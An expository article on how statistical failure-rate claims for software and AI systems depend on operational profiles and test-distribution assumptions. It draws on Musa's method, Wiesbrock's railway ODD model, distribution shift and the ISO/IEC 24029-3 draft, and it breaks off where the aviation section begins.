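# Operational Profiles and Test-Distribution Assumptions in Statistical Robustness Claims

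## What does a statistical robustness claim say, and about which inputs?

A statistical robustness claim is a claim about how often a system fails, such as that an image classifier mislabels at most one photograph in a thousand. Engineers make such claims about systems they cannot check exhaustively, including software that shuts down nuclear reactors, obstacle detectors on trains, and AI agents that write code. Assessors (the developer, a customer's testers or a regulator) run the system on a sample of inputs, count the failures, and infer a rate for the inputs they did not try. The inference holds only if inputs in use arrive in the same proportions as in the test, so the claim also depends on an assumption about future use.

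Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that mistaking one panda for a gibbon does not make a classifier defective, because testers can probably always find such a case and an error rate of one in 10,000 may be acceptable. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same distinction for ordinary programs, where a counterexample shows that failure is possible but not whether the failure rate exceeds a required limit.

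Probability applies even to a conventional program, which does the same thing every time it gets the same input, because the chance lies in which inputs arrive and when. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how some software experts once objected to using probability because such programs are deterministic. The answer that prevailed was that a program which fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever they recur exactly, but nobody knows beforehand which circumstances those are or when they will occur.

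### The failure rate is an average

Let f(x) equal 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 if it does not. The failure rate under a distribution P is the average of f, with each input weighted by its probability:

R_P = Σ P(x) f(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs and becomes an integral when they are continuous. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines the probability of misclassification per input this way. If a system's output varies from run to run, as a chatbot's does, f(x) becomes the probability of failure on x. Working with classes of input is often easier. If class i has probability p_i under P, and the system fails on a share r_i of the inputs in that class, then R_P = Σ p_i r_i. If the same system is used under another distribution Q and the failure rate within each class stays the same, only the weights change, and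 R_Q = Σ q_i r_i.

In Wiesbrock's example, a customer in Germany wants a classifier that tells cats from dogs with 90% accuracy, and hires two experienced testers to check it. The classifier is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Each tester picks 1,000 photographs, but in different proportions of cats to dogs.

| Mix of photographs | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
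| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% | 6% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% | 14% |
| Germany, about 3 dogs to 4 cats | 429 | 571 | 90.7% | 9.3% |

The first tester would approve the system and the second would reject it, though neither ran or scored the tests incorrectly. A tester could report any failure rate from 5% to 15% by choosing the mix of inputs, so the classifier has no single accuracy until someone specifies that mix.

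Spreading the tests evenly does not solve this problem. Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, wrote that testers must select samples independently and with the likelihoods of actual usage, and warned against substituting a uniform distribution. Real radar signals have a structure that almost all possible inputs lack, so a radar-processing program could pass any number of uniformly random tests without being tested on a single realistic signal. Hamlet makes a similar point about payroll files, whose fields follow regular patterns that random data would miss.

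### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the true failure rate is r and each test input is an independent draw from the same distribution. One test passes with probability 1 − r, and N tests all pass with probability (1 − r)^N. To show that the rate is below some limit r, the assessor picks N so large that a system sitting exactly at the limit would get through with only a small probability α:

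(1 − r)^N = α, and so N = ln α / ln(1 − r) ≈ ln(1/α) / r

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 99% confidence, r = 0.001 and α = 0.01. The formula gives 4.6052 / 0.0010005 ≈ 4,602.9, so the assessor needs 4,603 tests without a failure. A system with a failure rate above the limit would be even less likely to pass than one exactly at the limit. If N tests produce no failures, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 4.6/N at 99% confidence, or 3/N at 95%.

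Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a utility that volunteered to demonstrate this rate for a nuclear reactor's protection software. The software had to handle 5,000 simulated demands without failure, though they note that 4,603 would have been enough. A demand is a set of sensor readings that calls for a shutdown. Allowing one failure would have raised the number needed to 6,636. The number of failure-free tests needed grows as the failure rate to be demonstrated shrinks, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 at the same confidence.

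The 99% describes the method, which gives a bound above the true failure rate at least 99% of the time. A Bayesian version starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and ends with a probability about the rate itself. It needs 4,602 tests, one fewer. Both versions account for sampling error, the possibility that a bad system happened to be tested on easy inputs.

Even that protection depends on following the procedure. Littlewood and Wright observe that a system given the same test repeatedly will eventually pass, whatever its failure rate and even if nobody fixes it. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 63% chance of passing at least once in a hundred attempts. Developers who want to check the bound after every test and stop when they are satisfied with it need a method designed for this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing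 of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides one for AI agents. Its bound covers a narrower quantity, the probability that the next input reveals a kind of failure not yet seen. In its basic form, the method also requires independent inputs from the deployment distribution.

A statistical robustness claim can be wrong because of false assumptions as well as sampling error. Bishop and colleagues list two assumptions behind the reactor calculation: that each test is correctly judged a success or failure, and that each test case was as likely to be selected for testing as it is to occur in operation. If both hold, anyone can compute how much further successful tests raise confidence. Doubt about the assumptions lowers confidence, but the size of that reduction is much harder to compute and usually depends on expert judgment.

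More testing does not reduce that second kind of doubt. When the first cat-and-dog tester uses 1,000 photographs, the 95% interval around the 94% accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points either way, which already excludes the true 90.7%. With a million photographs in the same mix, the interval shrinks to about 0.05 points either way but is still centered on about 94%.

### Profile, test and deployment

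The phrase "the input distribution" can refer to three different things. The operational profile is a written statement of how often each kind of input is expected in use. Software engineers owe the practice of writing one largely to John Musa. The test distribution P is the process that actually produced the test inputs. The deployment distribution Q is the distribution of inputs the system actually receives in use, which nobody fully knows. A claim about use is sound when all three agree, or when the assessor has allowed for the differences.

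The declared profile, the test inputs and actual use can differ even in a single careful study. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that read official pages on chemicals and return the hazard statements listed there. Its declared profile gave probability 0.20 to substances with one hazard statement and 0.80 to substances with more, but these figures were not based on a usage log. The test inputs were nine substances, two with one statement and seven with more, which the paper describes as an ad hoc selection. That split is close to the profile, but it does not make the seven substances typical of all those with several statements. The study has no data on Q, what users of such a system would really ask, as the paper acknowledges.

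Ordinary machine-learning practice creates a similar gap. Zhao and colleagues point out that the usual accuracy test assumes the test set represents the operational profile, but developers normally balance training data across categories so that the model does well on every one. Test data held out from such a collection will also be balanced, while the inputs the model receives in operation seldom are.

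Hamlet had a more basic worry, that for some programs no distribution describes the usage. If usage follows no stable pattern, R_Q is not a fixed number that a test can estimate. He also worried that a large program may consist of many special cases, so that good behaviour in a busy part is no evidence about a part that hardly anyone uses. This second problem is less serious for a failure rate, because although a failure in a rarely used part could still kill somebody, that part has little weight in the average.

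### Why an operational design domain is not enough

Developers of automated vehicles and trains already specify an operational design domain (ODD), the range of weather, roads, times of day and other conditions for which they designed the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) treats the ODD as a region within the space of everything the system could encounter. Such a region defines which conditions are included, but not how often each one occurs.

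Both of Wiesbrock's testers used inputs from the domain "photographs of cats and dogs", but their results differed by eight points. Similarly, an ODD that includes rain doesn't specify whether it rains on 2% of journeys or 60%. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore distinguishes "in-ODD" from "in-distribution", and calls for developers to define both a validated ODD and a joint distribution of inputs and outputs.

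The difference between completeness and representativeness affects how testers choose cases. Combinatorial testing, a standard technique for conventional software, tries to cover the combinations of conditions with few tests. This serves completeness, which requires every relevant condition to appear somewhere in the test set. Representativeness also requires the right proportions. In Wiesbrock's example, 3/7 of the pictures show dogs and one dog in three is black, so black dogs make up 1/7 of the pictures, or about 14%. A test set with equal numbers of black dogs, other dogs, black cats and other cats would contain 25% black dogs. It would cover all four classes but still give the wrong average, unless the classifier did equally well on all of them.

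### Independent draws, and three ways for a distribution to shift

The zero-failure bound assumes that inputs are independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that every input comes from the same distribution. "Independent" means that knowing one input gives no information about the next, as with repeated throws of a die. Littlewood and Wright call independence an idealisation, though a reasonable one for a reactor, where demands are far apart in time.

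In the chemical study, Tunctürk and colleagues submitted each of the nine substances ten times to each of three models and obtained 267 usable results, but they put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. One model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, failed on 7 of 69 runs with multi-statement substances, and all seven failures came from a single substance. When they counted every run as a separate piece of evidence, their estimates of that model's overall failure rate ranged from 8% to 13%, depending on their prior assumptions. When they counted each substance as one piece of evidence instead, the range was 12% to 42%.

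The assumption that P and Q are identical can fail in several ways, which researchers classify by what stays the same between P and Q. Here, x is the input and y is the correct answer.

In covariate shift, the frequencies of inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. For a deterministic system, f(x) stays the same and only the weights in the average change. But if the tests included no night images, reweighting their results can't provide any information about f on those images.

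In label shift, the frequencies of the correct answers change, while the inputs that go with each answer keep the same distribution. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of flu becoming more common without any change in its symptoms. A given cough is then more likely to mean flu, so this is not covariate shift. The failure rate within each true class stays the same, as in the cat-and-dog example. That example can be both kinds of shift at once, because a clear photograph leaves no doubt about which animal it shows. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the two assumptions can hold together when the input fully determines the label.

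In concept shift, the correct answers change while the inputs keep their frequencies. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which are revised over time. Because f(x) changes, an answer that counted as a success under the old criteria may be a failure under the new ones, and an assessor who monitors only the inputs won't detect the change.

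### Whole inputs and small disturbances of one input

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "robustness" in a narrower sense, called local robustness: whether a classifier still gives the right answer when a small disturbance, such as sensor noise, is added to one input, such as a photograph of a cat. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the probabilistic version as the chance of a right answer when the disturbance comes from a stated distribution around that input. Adversarial robustness is stricter and requires a right answer under every permitted disturbance.

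A distribution of noise around one photograph covers variations of that photograph, not the range of photographs a classifier will receive. A classifier might keep the right answer under 99.9% of disturbances to one picture and still fail on a tenth of new pictures. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that answers "dog" to everything. It is perfectly stable because no disturbance changes its output, but on the German mix it would be wrong about every cat, or 57% of the time.

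Wang and colleagues measure the robustness of the whole classifier by averaging local robustness over the input distribution. That average depends on the distributions of both inputs and disturbances, and an assessor has to justify both. The disturbance distribution gets less scrutiny than it should. They report that earlier work assumed a known disturbance distribution, commonly Gaussian or uniform, but only as an illustration, since the real one is rarely known. Adversarial robustness doesn't require a disturbance distribution because it considers every permitted disturbance, however unlikely. Its average over many photographs still depends on the input distribution, for example on how many of them show dogs.

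## How is an operational profile built?

John Musa developed the standard method at AT&T Bell Laboratories and published it in *The operational profile in software reliability engineering* (1992) and *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). He and two co-authors had introduced the concept in a 1987 textbook to make tests realistic and to make reliability measurements reflect that realism, as he recalls in *The Operational Profile* (1996). By 1993 he was also using profiles to divide development effort among a product's functions. Errors in the profile matter less for this purpose than for measuring reliability. A team that thinks a function accounts for 15% of use, when the true figure is 12%, will still spend its time sensibly, but the same error directly affects a computed failure rate.

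### From customers to operations

Musa's method starts with the people who buy a system and works down to the tasks the software performs. At each of five steps, the engineer divides use into finer groups and estimates each group's share.

1. The customer profile groups buyers who will use the system in the same way. For an office telephone exchange, these might be hospitals and companies.
2. The user profile groups the people who operate the system, such as switchboard attendants, ordinary callers and maintenance staff. They need not be the buyers.
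3. The system-mode profile separates the states in which people use the system differently, such as normal traffic and overload.
4. The functional profile lists tasks as users see them, such as transferring a call. Engineers can write it before anyone has designed the software.
5. The operational profile lists tasks as the finished software carries them out. One function may turn into several operations, and testers choose their tests from this list.

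The shares at each level are multiplied by the shares at the level above. In an invented example, hospitals account for 40% of an exchange's use and companies for 60%. Attendants produce 30% of the use in hospitals and 10% in companies, so they produce 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18 of all use. If half of attendants' use is transferring calls, transfers by attendants have a probability of 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. This last step is correct only if "half" is the average over all attendants' use. A figure from hospitals alone could be badly wrong for companies.

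A later, shorter version of the method, described in the University of Texas at Austin's *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), begins by identifying who or what initiates each operation: a type of user, an external system, or the system itself. Its example is Fone Follower, a service that forwards calls to the number a subscriber has entered for that time. Musa adapted the example from an AT&T project, changing the name and some details, and printed the whole profile in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering (SRE) Maturity Model* (1999). The last column of the table below shows each probability multiplied by 5,000, the number of demands in the reactor test described earlier.

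| Operation | Probability | Expected number in 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 900 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 | 850 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 | 850 |
| Fax call | 0.15 | 750 |
| Voice call, pager, answered on page | 0.12 | 600 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered on page | 0.10 | 500 |
| Entry of phone numbers | 0.10 | 500 |
| Audit of part of the number database | 0.009 | 45 |
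| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 | 2.5 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 | 2.5 |
| Recover from hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.005 |

If testers drew 5,000 operations at random from this profile, they would have about a 0.5% chance of testing recovery from a hardware failure even once. Dividing the tests equally among the 11 operations would overtest recovery, giving it 9% of the tests, about 90,000 times its share of use. In Musa's maturity model, which ranks organisations by how they practise reliability engineering, an equal division among functions marks the lowest of five levels.

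In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa explains that testers run each operation mainly in proportion to its use, but adjust the frequency for operations that are critical or carried over from an earlier release. This is a sensible way to find serious faults, but it deliberately makes the test distribution differ from the operational profile. Testers who want the failure rate in use therefore have to record the adjustments and reweight the results to match the profile.

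### What a list of operations leaves out

The profile above has one number for fax calls and no information about the faxes. Musa's testers fill that gap by dividing an operation's possible inputs into classes that the software processes differently, then choosing among the classes with equal probability. For a fax call, one such class is a forwarding number in the local calling area. If nine faxes in ten go to local numbers, equal choice will give local forwarding too few tests. Equal choice applies the uniform distribution that Hamlet warned against to the classes within an operation.

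Gittens, Lutfiyya and Bauer argued in *An extended operational profile model* (2004) that in most industrial applications, operations alone do not adequately represent how people use software, and they proposed a wider definition. One definition in *Operational profiles*, a set of University of Washington teaching notes, avoids this gap by treating the profile as a probability density over the entire input space. Nobody could write down that density for a telephone service, let alone a camera, so engineers must choose which features of the input to assign frequencies to.

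A list of operations also omits the environment, such as the number of calls arriving at once or the state of the network. Musa addresses this with load tests, which run the test cases together at random times under conditions meant to resemble the field. But the tester still needs to know how often each condition occurs, and the 11 probabilities don't include that.

A profile that lists only operations is useless for an obstacle detector on a train. The detector performs a single operation over and over, so its profile would have one line with probability 1. Its failure rate depends entirely on the data and the environment.

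### Giving frequencies to an ODD

Wiesbrock starts from the conditions instead. His method turns an ODD into what he calls a probabilistically extended ontology. His worked example is automatic train operation, in which software drives the train and must detect anything on or near the track.

An ontology is a formal description of the things that can occur in a domain, their properties and their relations. Wiesbrock's ontology covers the weather, the track, signals, roads that cross the line, stations, forests, the train and some cars. Each property has a small number of classes. Temperature, for example, can be very cold, cold, chilly, warm or hot. The classes of a property don't overlap and together they cover all its values, so every situation in the ODD belongs to exactly one combination of classes. Each combination is an abstract test case, and the goal is to find a probability for each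 one.

The modeller next finds each class's marginal frequency, which is how often the class occurs regardless of everything else. Each season gets 0.25. Among types of railway line, urban lines get 0.1 and freight lines 0.4. Wind speed in Germany follows a Weibull distribution, so the modeller enters the distribution's parameters and a program computes the share of strong winds.

Marginal frequencies alone would allow snow in a heatwave, so the modeller also states how properties depend on each other. Some dependencies are logical, such as "no snow when it is warm or hot". Suppose that 30% of days are cold, 70% are warm and 5% have snow (again, invented figures). If temperature and snow were independent, 3.5% of days would be warm and snowy. Setting that combination to zero forces the other three:

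| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

The totals are still the ones the modeller looked up. Statisticians call any joint distribution with the required totals a coupling.

Other dependencies are matters of degree. Temperature tends to rise until midday and then fall, and the modeller can describe this with a curve F, where F(t) is the typical temperature at time t. Many couplings have the right totals for both temperature and time of day. The program picks the coupling π that stays closest to the curve, which means the one that minimises

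Σ π(T, t) · |T − F(t)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of a temperature T and a time t. This is an optimal transport problem, a well-studied kind of problem about moving a quantity from one arrangement to another at the least cost, and standard software solves it.

Real temperatures don't follow a curve that tightly, so the modeller can add noise. Probability then falls off with distance from the curve in proportion to exp(−β d²), where d is the number of classes between two values and the parameter β controls the rate. The program then rescales the table until its rows and columns again have the right totals. A large β gives a sharp dependency, and as β approaches zero the two properties become independent.

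High-speed railway lines have long, nearly straight sections, while urban lines have short ones with tighter curves. Wiesbrock orders the line types from urban to high-speed, orders the lengths and curvatures too, and then needs only the label "linear" to specify the dependency.

From these inputs, a program computes a Bayesian network, which splits a joint distribution into smaller pieces. Each piece gives the probabilities for one property once the properties it depends on are known. In the railway model, for example, the track sections depend on the line type. The modeller could write the network directly, but would then have to fill in a table of conditional probabilities for every property and revise the tables whenever someone split or merged a class. Wiesbrock considers that unmanageable for a realistic ODD. His own method does not allow circular dependencies. Where properties depend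 on each other, the modeller adds common causes. Fog and a low sun, for instance, often occur together because both depend on the time of day.

To draw a test case, the program follows the network from causes to effects. It draws a line type, then the number of track sections (three to seven), then a length, a curvature and a direction for each section. The result might be a track of five sections that begins with a short left-hand curve. The program then draws a number for each class, so that "fast", defined as 50 to 150 km/h, might become 87 km/h. A simulator can then render the scene as images for the detector. Engineers in the AI-LOK research project tried out these steps with a rudimentary railway model.

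### When to stop refining

A modeller could split classes indefinitely, so Wiesbrock uses the uniformity hypothesis as a stopping rule: the modeller refines the classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same for any samples from one class. This uniformity matters because the formula R_Q = Σ q_i r_i weights each class by its frequency q_i but ignores the mix of inputs within it. The result is correct for operational use only if r_i would be the same for the inputs that testers drew and the inputs that will arrive.

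The speed class shows what happens when this fails. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of obstacles between 50 and 100 km/h, and 1% between 100 and 150. Drawing speeds uniformly from the whole class gives a failure rate of 0.55%. If trains in this class spend 90% of their time below 100 km/h, the true rate is 0.19%. Splitting the class at 100 km/h and finding how often trains run in each half would remove the error.

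The modeller has to choose the classes before testing, when nobody knows where the failure rate changes. A partition that suits one detector may also be too coarse for its successor, which fails in different places. Wiesbrock concedes that modellers with realistic resources can hardly refine the partition systematically. He advises them to model as finely as possible, because he considers any approximation of the real distribution better than none.

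### Why joint frequencies are harder to get than marginal ones

Finer modelling takes more work because the number of joint frequencies to estimate is the product of the number of values each property can take, rather than the sum. This is already clear with five of the weather properties in the railway model.

| Properties included | Marginal frequencies needed | Joint frequencies needed |
|---|---|---|
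| Temperature (5 classes) | 5 | 5 |
| + rainfall, including snow (4) | 9 | 20 |
| + visibility (4) | 13 | 80 |
| + wind (4) | 17 | 320 |
| + season (4) | 21 | 1,280 |

Ruling out snow in warm or hot weather removes only 128 of the 1,280 combinations. The track can vary in far more ways. With only two classes of length, two of curvature and two directions, there are eight kinds of section, so a track of three to seven sections can take 8³ + 8⁴ + 8⁵ + 8⁶ + 8⁷ = 2,396,672 forms. Combining these with the weather gives about three billion situations, not counting variations in signals or cars.

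Measuring so many frequencies takes far more data. Estimating the frequency of a class that occurs a quarter of the time, with a standard error of 10% of that frequency, takes about 300 independent observations. For a combination that occurs once in 1,280 observations, the same precision takes almost 128,000. Weather on consecutive days is not independent, so a long record provides fewer independent observations than it has entries.

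Often there are no data on how frequently conditions occur together. A weather service records fog and a railway institute records curves, but neither has much reason to record how often trains meet fog on a tight curve. Christensen, Köster and colleagues observe in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) that the relationships between parameters are almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on something as complex as the weather.

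Even if an assessor gets the marginal frequencies exactly right, the failure rate can remain uncertain. Suppose it is winter 25% of the time and foggy 10% of the time. Winter fog could then occur anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time. If a detector misses one obstacle in ten in winter fog and none in other conditions, its failure rate is between 0% and 1%. Assuming that fog and winter are independent gives 0.25%, which could be too high or up to four times too low.

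Wiesbrock's method produces all the joint frequencies from the marginal figures and a few dependencies that the modeller supplies. The program fills in the rest with a default coupling or with independence. Some of these defaults are unrealistic. The railway model treats all the actors as independent and gives them constant speeds over fixed intervals, so its cars do not slow down as they approach a crossing. Wiesbrock acknowledges this simplification, and a modeller could correct it, but only after noticing that it matters.

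### Where the numbers come from

Field logs are the best source of joint frequencies because each entry records which conditions occurred together, provided that someone chose to log them. However, they describe an existing system and its users. For new products, Musa says in the StickyMinds article that engineers often don't know how much data their own company has. A previous release or a similar system may supply usage rates, and the business case for a new product usually includes estimates of them, since they were needed to show that it would make money. He thinks engineers can usually make reasonable estimates if nothing else is available.

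Estimated profiles were probably common in practice. In Musa's maturity model, organisations at levels two to four may estimate the operational profile, and only those at level five are expected to base it on field data from a similar release or project. A business case is also a forecast by people who want the product approved, so its usage figures warrant some caution.

Public statistics are cheap and independent of the developer, and Wiesbrock relies on them heavily. But they often count something other than the system's inputs. His figure of three dogs to four cats describes the animals that live in Germany, and it applies to photographs only if the average dog is photographed as often as the average cat. The railway model has the same problem with time. It gives each season a probability of 0.25 and each part of the day a probability proportional to its length, regardless of how many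 trains run then. If most trains run by day, darkness should get less weight than its length implies.

A railway's operational profile also depends on whether conditions are counted per kilometre, per journey or per picture. A train at 50 km/h spends three times as long on a kilometre of track as one at 150 km/h, so its camera takes three times as many pictures there. An assessor who wants a failure rate per picture therefore needs frequencies per picture.

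Physical assumptions can replace data where there is a real symmetry. Wiesbrock gives left-hand and right-hand curves a probability of 0.5 each, because a left-hand curve becomes a right-hand curve on the way back. This reasoning is convincing for any line with equal traffic in both directions. Other assumptions in the model are less well justified. The number of track sections is drawn uniformly from three to seven for simplicity, and the movements of trains and cars also follow uniform distributions.

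Simulation can supply frequencies that follow from known mechanisms. For example, a traffic simulator could estimate how often a car and a train reach a crossing together, given the train timetable and the road traffic. The estimate would be no more accurate than those inputs. Wiesbrock's process instead uses simulation mostly to draw sample scenes from the finished profile and show them to the future users, who can object if the scenes look wrong.

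That makes it a way of collecting expert judgement, which every profile needs somewhere, because no table of statistics contains the right value of β or the shape of F. Experts are also the only source for rare conditions that nobody has recorded. People notice an impossible scene much more easily than a condition that occurs twice as often as it should, so looking at samples is a better check on the ontology than on the probabilities. Wiesbrock suggests checking the probabilities against empirical statistics, using the tests of fit that a later section covers. He also sees the written model as a requirements document whose numbers the customer and the developer can argue about before testing and an auditor can read afterwards.

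Christensen and colleagues take the opposite route and infer the conditions from data that a system has already collected. Each recorded condition, such as a combination of altitude and speed, becomes a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter. A program surrounds every point with a bell-shaped function α_i, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance, and combines them:

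α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − α_i(x))

A condition x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold, which the program sets using held-out data. Unlike a list of separate ranges, the resulting region can reflect relationships between parameters, so it can exclude a combination of altitude and speed that never occurs even though each value is common by itself. The method was tested on synthetic problems and a real aviation case.

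The result is still an ODD, not a profile. Before computing the region, the program merges nearly identical records and stores a count of how often the system visited each condition. The count does not affect the region's shape, so a condition seen once contributes as much as one seen 10,000 times. An assessor could turn the stored counts into frequencies, but these would reflect how the data were collected. For example, they would overstate how common bad weather is if the flight tests had deliberately targeted it.

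### The objection from open environments

An obvious objection is that building an operational profile for an open environment is hopeless. A railway meets conditions that no one thought to list, and the listed conditions have too many combinations for anyone to know their probabilities. Wiesbrock raises this objection himself and admits that the task seems unrealistic at first sight.

He replies in part that the modeller never writes down the joint probabilities. The marginal figures and the dependencies fit on a readable diagram, and a program can recompute the rest whenever someone changes a class. This addresses the labour of building a profile, but it doesn't make the computed probabilities true, and the winter fog example shows how much can depend on them.

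Wiesbrock also cites earlier experiments in which he and his colleagues found that even rough statistical models gave significantly better results than combinatorial testing. Musa similarly argued that a profile with errors is far better than none. Both comparisons are right, and they are enough for deciding where to spend test effort. But a confidence bound also needs the profile to be close to actual use, and a profile can be much better than an equal division of tests without being close. The railway model can't yet show whether its profile is close enough, because Wiesbrock leaves a full trial on a concrete AI system as the next step.

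Unlisted conditions are the harder part of the objection. An ODD helps a little, because the operator can keep the train out of conditions beyond it. But Wiesbrock's method assumes that the ontology covers the ODD completely, and Christensen and colleagues report that ODDs for complex systems are often incomplete. A missing condition has zero probability in the profile, so no test drawn from the profile will include it. The modeller could add an "other" class and guess its frequency, but couldn't draw a test case from it.

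How much an incomplete ontology matters depends on the claim. If the ontology leaves out a share ε of real situations and the system fails in all of them, the failure rate in use is (1 − ε) times the rate for the listed situations, plus ε. For the cat-and-dog classifier, with an allowed failure rate of 10%, an ε of one in a thousand hardly matters. Wiesbrock also mentions a requirement to detect people on the track with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. A detector that never failed in the listed situations could still fall short of that requirement if the ontology left out more than one in a million of the situations in which someone is on the track.

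## What do standards and regulators require assessors to declare?

An operational profile takes enough work that many developers will write one only if a customer, standard or regulator requires it. Nearly all current standards require a domain, which is a description of the conditions in which the system should work, but hardly any require developers to state how often each condition occurs.

### The draft ISO standard on statistical methods

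The standard closest to the subject is ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote the December 2025 draft (ISO, 2025). National standards bodies finished voting on it on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's project record. It was still a draft in early September, so the final wording may differ.

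In ISO documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The requirements in the draft that matter most for a statistical claim are these:

1. The assessor documents the intended domain of use and its relevant attributes.
2. The assessor states whether the claim concerns in-domain or out-of-distribution robustness. For a recogniser of German as spoken in Germany, background noise is an in-domain difficulty and Austrian German is out of distribution.
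3. The assessor sets a threshold before the assessment and justifies it.
4. The test data cover the domain as far as possible and are "complete and representative". The assessor documents how people or programs selected, generated or altered them.
5. After release, someone regularly collects data representative of actual use and tests the system again with the same thresholds. The frequency depends on the risk.

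ISO also counts a change of proportions as out-of-distribution. Its example is a speech system whose intended domain has equal numbers of male and female German speakers, but 80% of the speakers in actual use are male. The observed performance can then differ, which ISO calls a robustness concern. Suppose the system fails on 6% of men's recordings and 2% of women's (invented figures). Its failure rate is 4% on the intended mix and 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 5.2% on the actual one. The system would meet a 5% limit when tested on the intended mix but exceed it in use, even though every speaker belongs to the domain.

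The example works only if someone has written down the equal split, which the draft doesn't require. Elsewhere ISO says a domain can be, for instance, a set of bounded attributes. An assessor who lists "speaker: male or female" has given an attribute and its possible values, but not the proportion of speakers with each value.

### What the draft leaves out

The draft requires assessors only to describe the data by its "appropriate characteristics". It mentions "expected distribution" once, as an option alongside ranges, categories, format, missing values and noise, and does not require a probability distribution over the domain. By contrast, IEC 61508, the older general standard for functional safety, lists a match between test and operational distributions among its assumptions for statistical testing.

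It also does not require a sample size or a confidence level. Assessors must consider a system robust to a particular disturbance, such as typing errors, if the measured failure rate is below the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, a system could pass with no failures in ten tests, although the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 26%. It takes 299 tests without a failure to bring that bound below 1%.

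The draft mentions confidence intervals only in an example about bootstrap resampling, where a developer retrains the model on many resampled versions of its data. Those intervals show how much performance depends on the training data, not how often the finished system fails. One method in the draft treats robustness as a statistical hypothesis and compares an estimated probability of failure with a critical value, but it concerns local robustness, around one input at a time.

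Finally, the ISO draft requires representative data but doesn't define "representative" or name a test for it. Some data must represent the domain, some must represent a disturbance such as noise, and data collected after release must represent actual use. An assessor could meet the requirement for disturbances with a good collection of noisy recordings that doesn't show how common noise is.

Another method in the draft measures the drop in performance between normal and abnormal conditions. The performance of a system that fails on 20% of normal inputs and 21% of abnormal ones drops by one percentage point. The performance of one that fails on 1% and 4% drops by three, so it counts as less robust, though it fails far less often in both conditions. A threshold on the drop therefore doesn't limit the failure rate in use.

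### Provisions that partly make up for missing frequencies

Assessors who divide the domain into regions must justify the division to avoid skewing the evaluation, and they must judge each region against its own threshold. If the true failure rate r_i in every region is at most t, then R_Q = Σ q_i r_i is also at most t, whatever the frequencies q_i, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest component. In the speech example, a 5% threshold for each sex would have exposed the problem before release, since the system fails on 6% of men's recordings.

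This requires a much larger test. Showing a failure rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 tests without failure in each part. The railway model described earlier has 1,152 possible combinations of weather and season, so it would need about 344,000 tests even without varying the track. The protection also covers only shifts between parts, not changes in the mix of inputs within a part.

Re-testing on data from use, the other safeguard, would eventually reveal the 80% male user base. How soon depends on the sample size, which the draft again does not specify. With a true failure rate of 5.2%, a sample of 200 recordings would still show a rate below 5% about 40% of the time.

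ISO has a reasonable case for leaving numbers out of the standard, which has to serve speech recognisers, medical scanners and factory sensors. No single sample size or confidence level would suit them all. But ISO could require assessors to state the figures they used, just as it already requires them to choose and justify their own thresholds.

### The two earlier parts of the series

Part 1, which ISO (2021) published as a technical report, is an overview and sets no requirements. In some ways it comes closer to a statistical claim than the draft of Part 3 does. It describes a data set that spans the distribution of interest for the application, and an appropriate statistical test to decide whether the model is robust enough. It also states that no general method exists for judging whether a data set is relevant, and that this often rests on human judgement.

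Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for a whole set of inputs. It defines a domain as a set of possible inputs characterised by attributes of the environment, and requires those attributes to be clear. In one example, a face-capture system needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face in view.

A list of attributes with limits is enough for a proof, because a property that holds for every input holds however often each one occurs. A statistical result also depends on those frequencies. The draft of Part 3 nevertheless uses the same idea of a domain and refers readers to Part 2 for details. This reuse probably explains why the draft has so much on attributes and so little on frequencies, though ISO gives no reason.

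Assessors who prove local robustness still need frequencies because, as ISO points out, a guarantee about one test image does not cover the other images in the data set.

### Aviation

In its Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets objectives for companies seeking approval of machine-learning systems that assist or work with people. The objectives are a precursor to future rules and are not yet binding.

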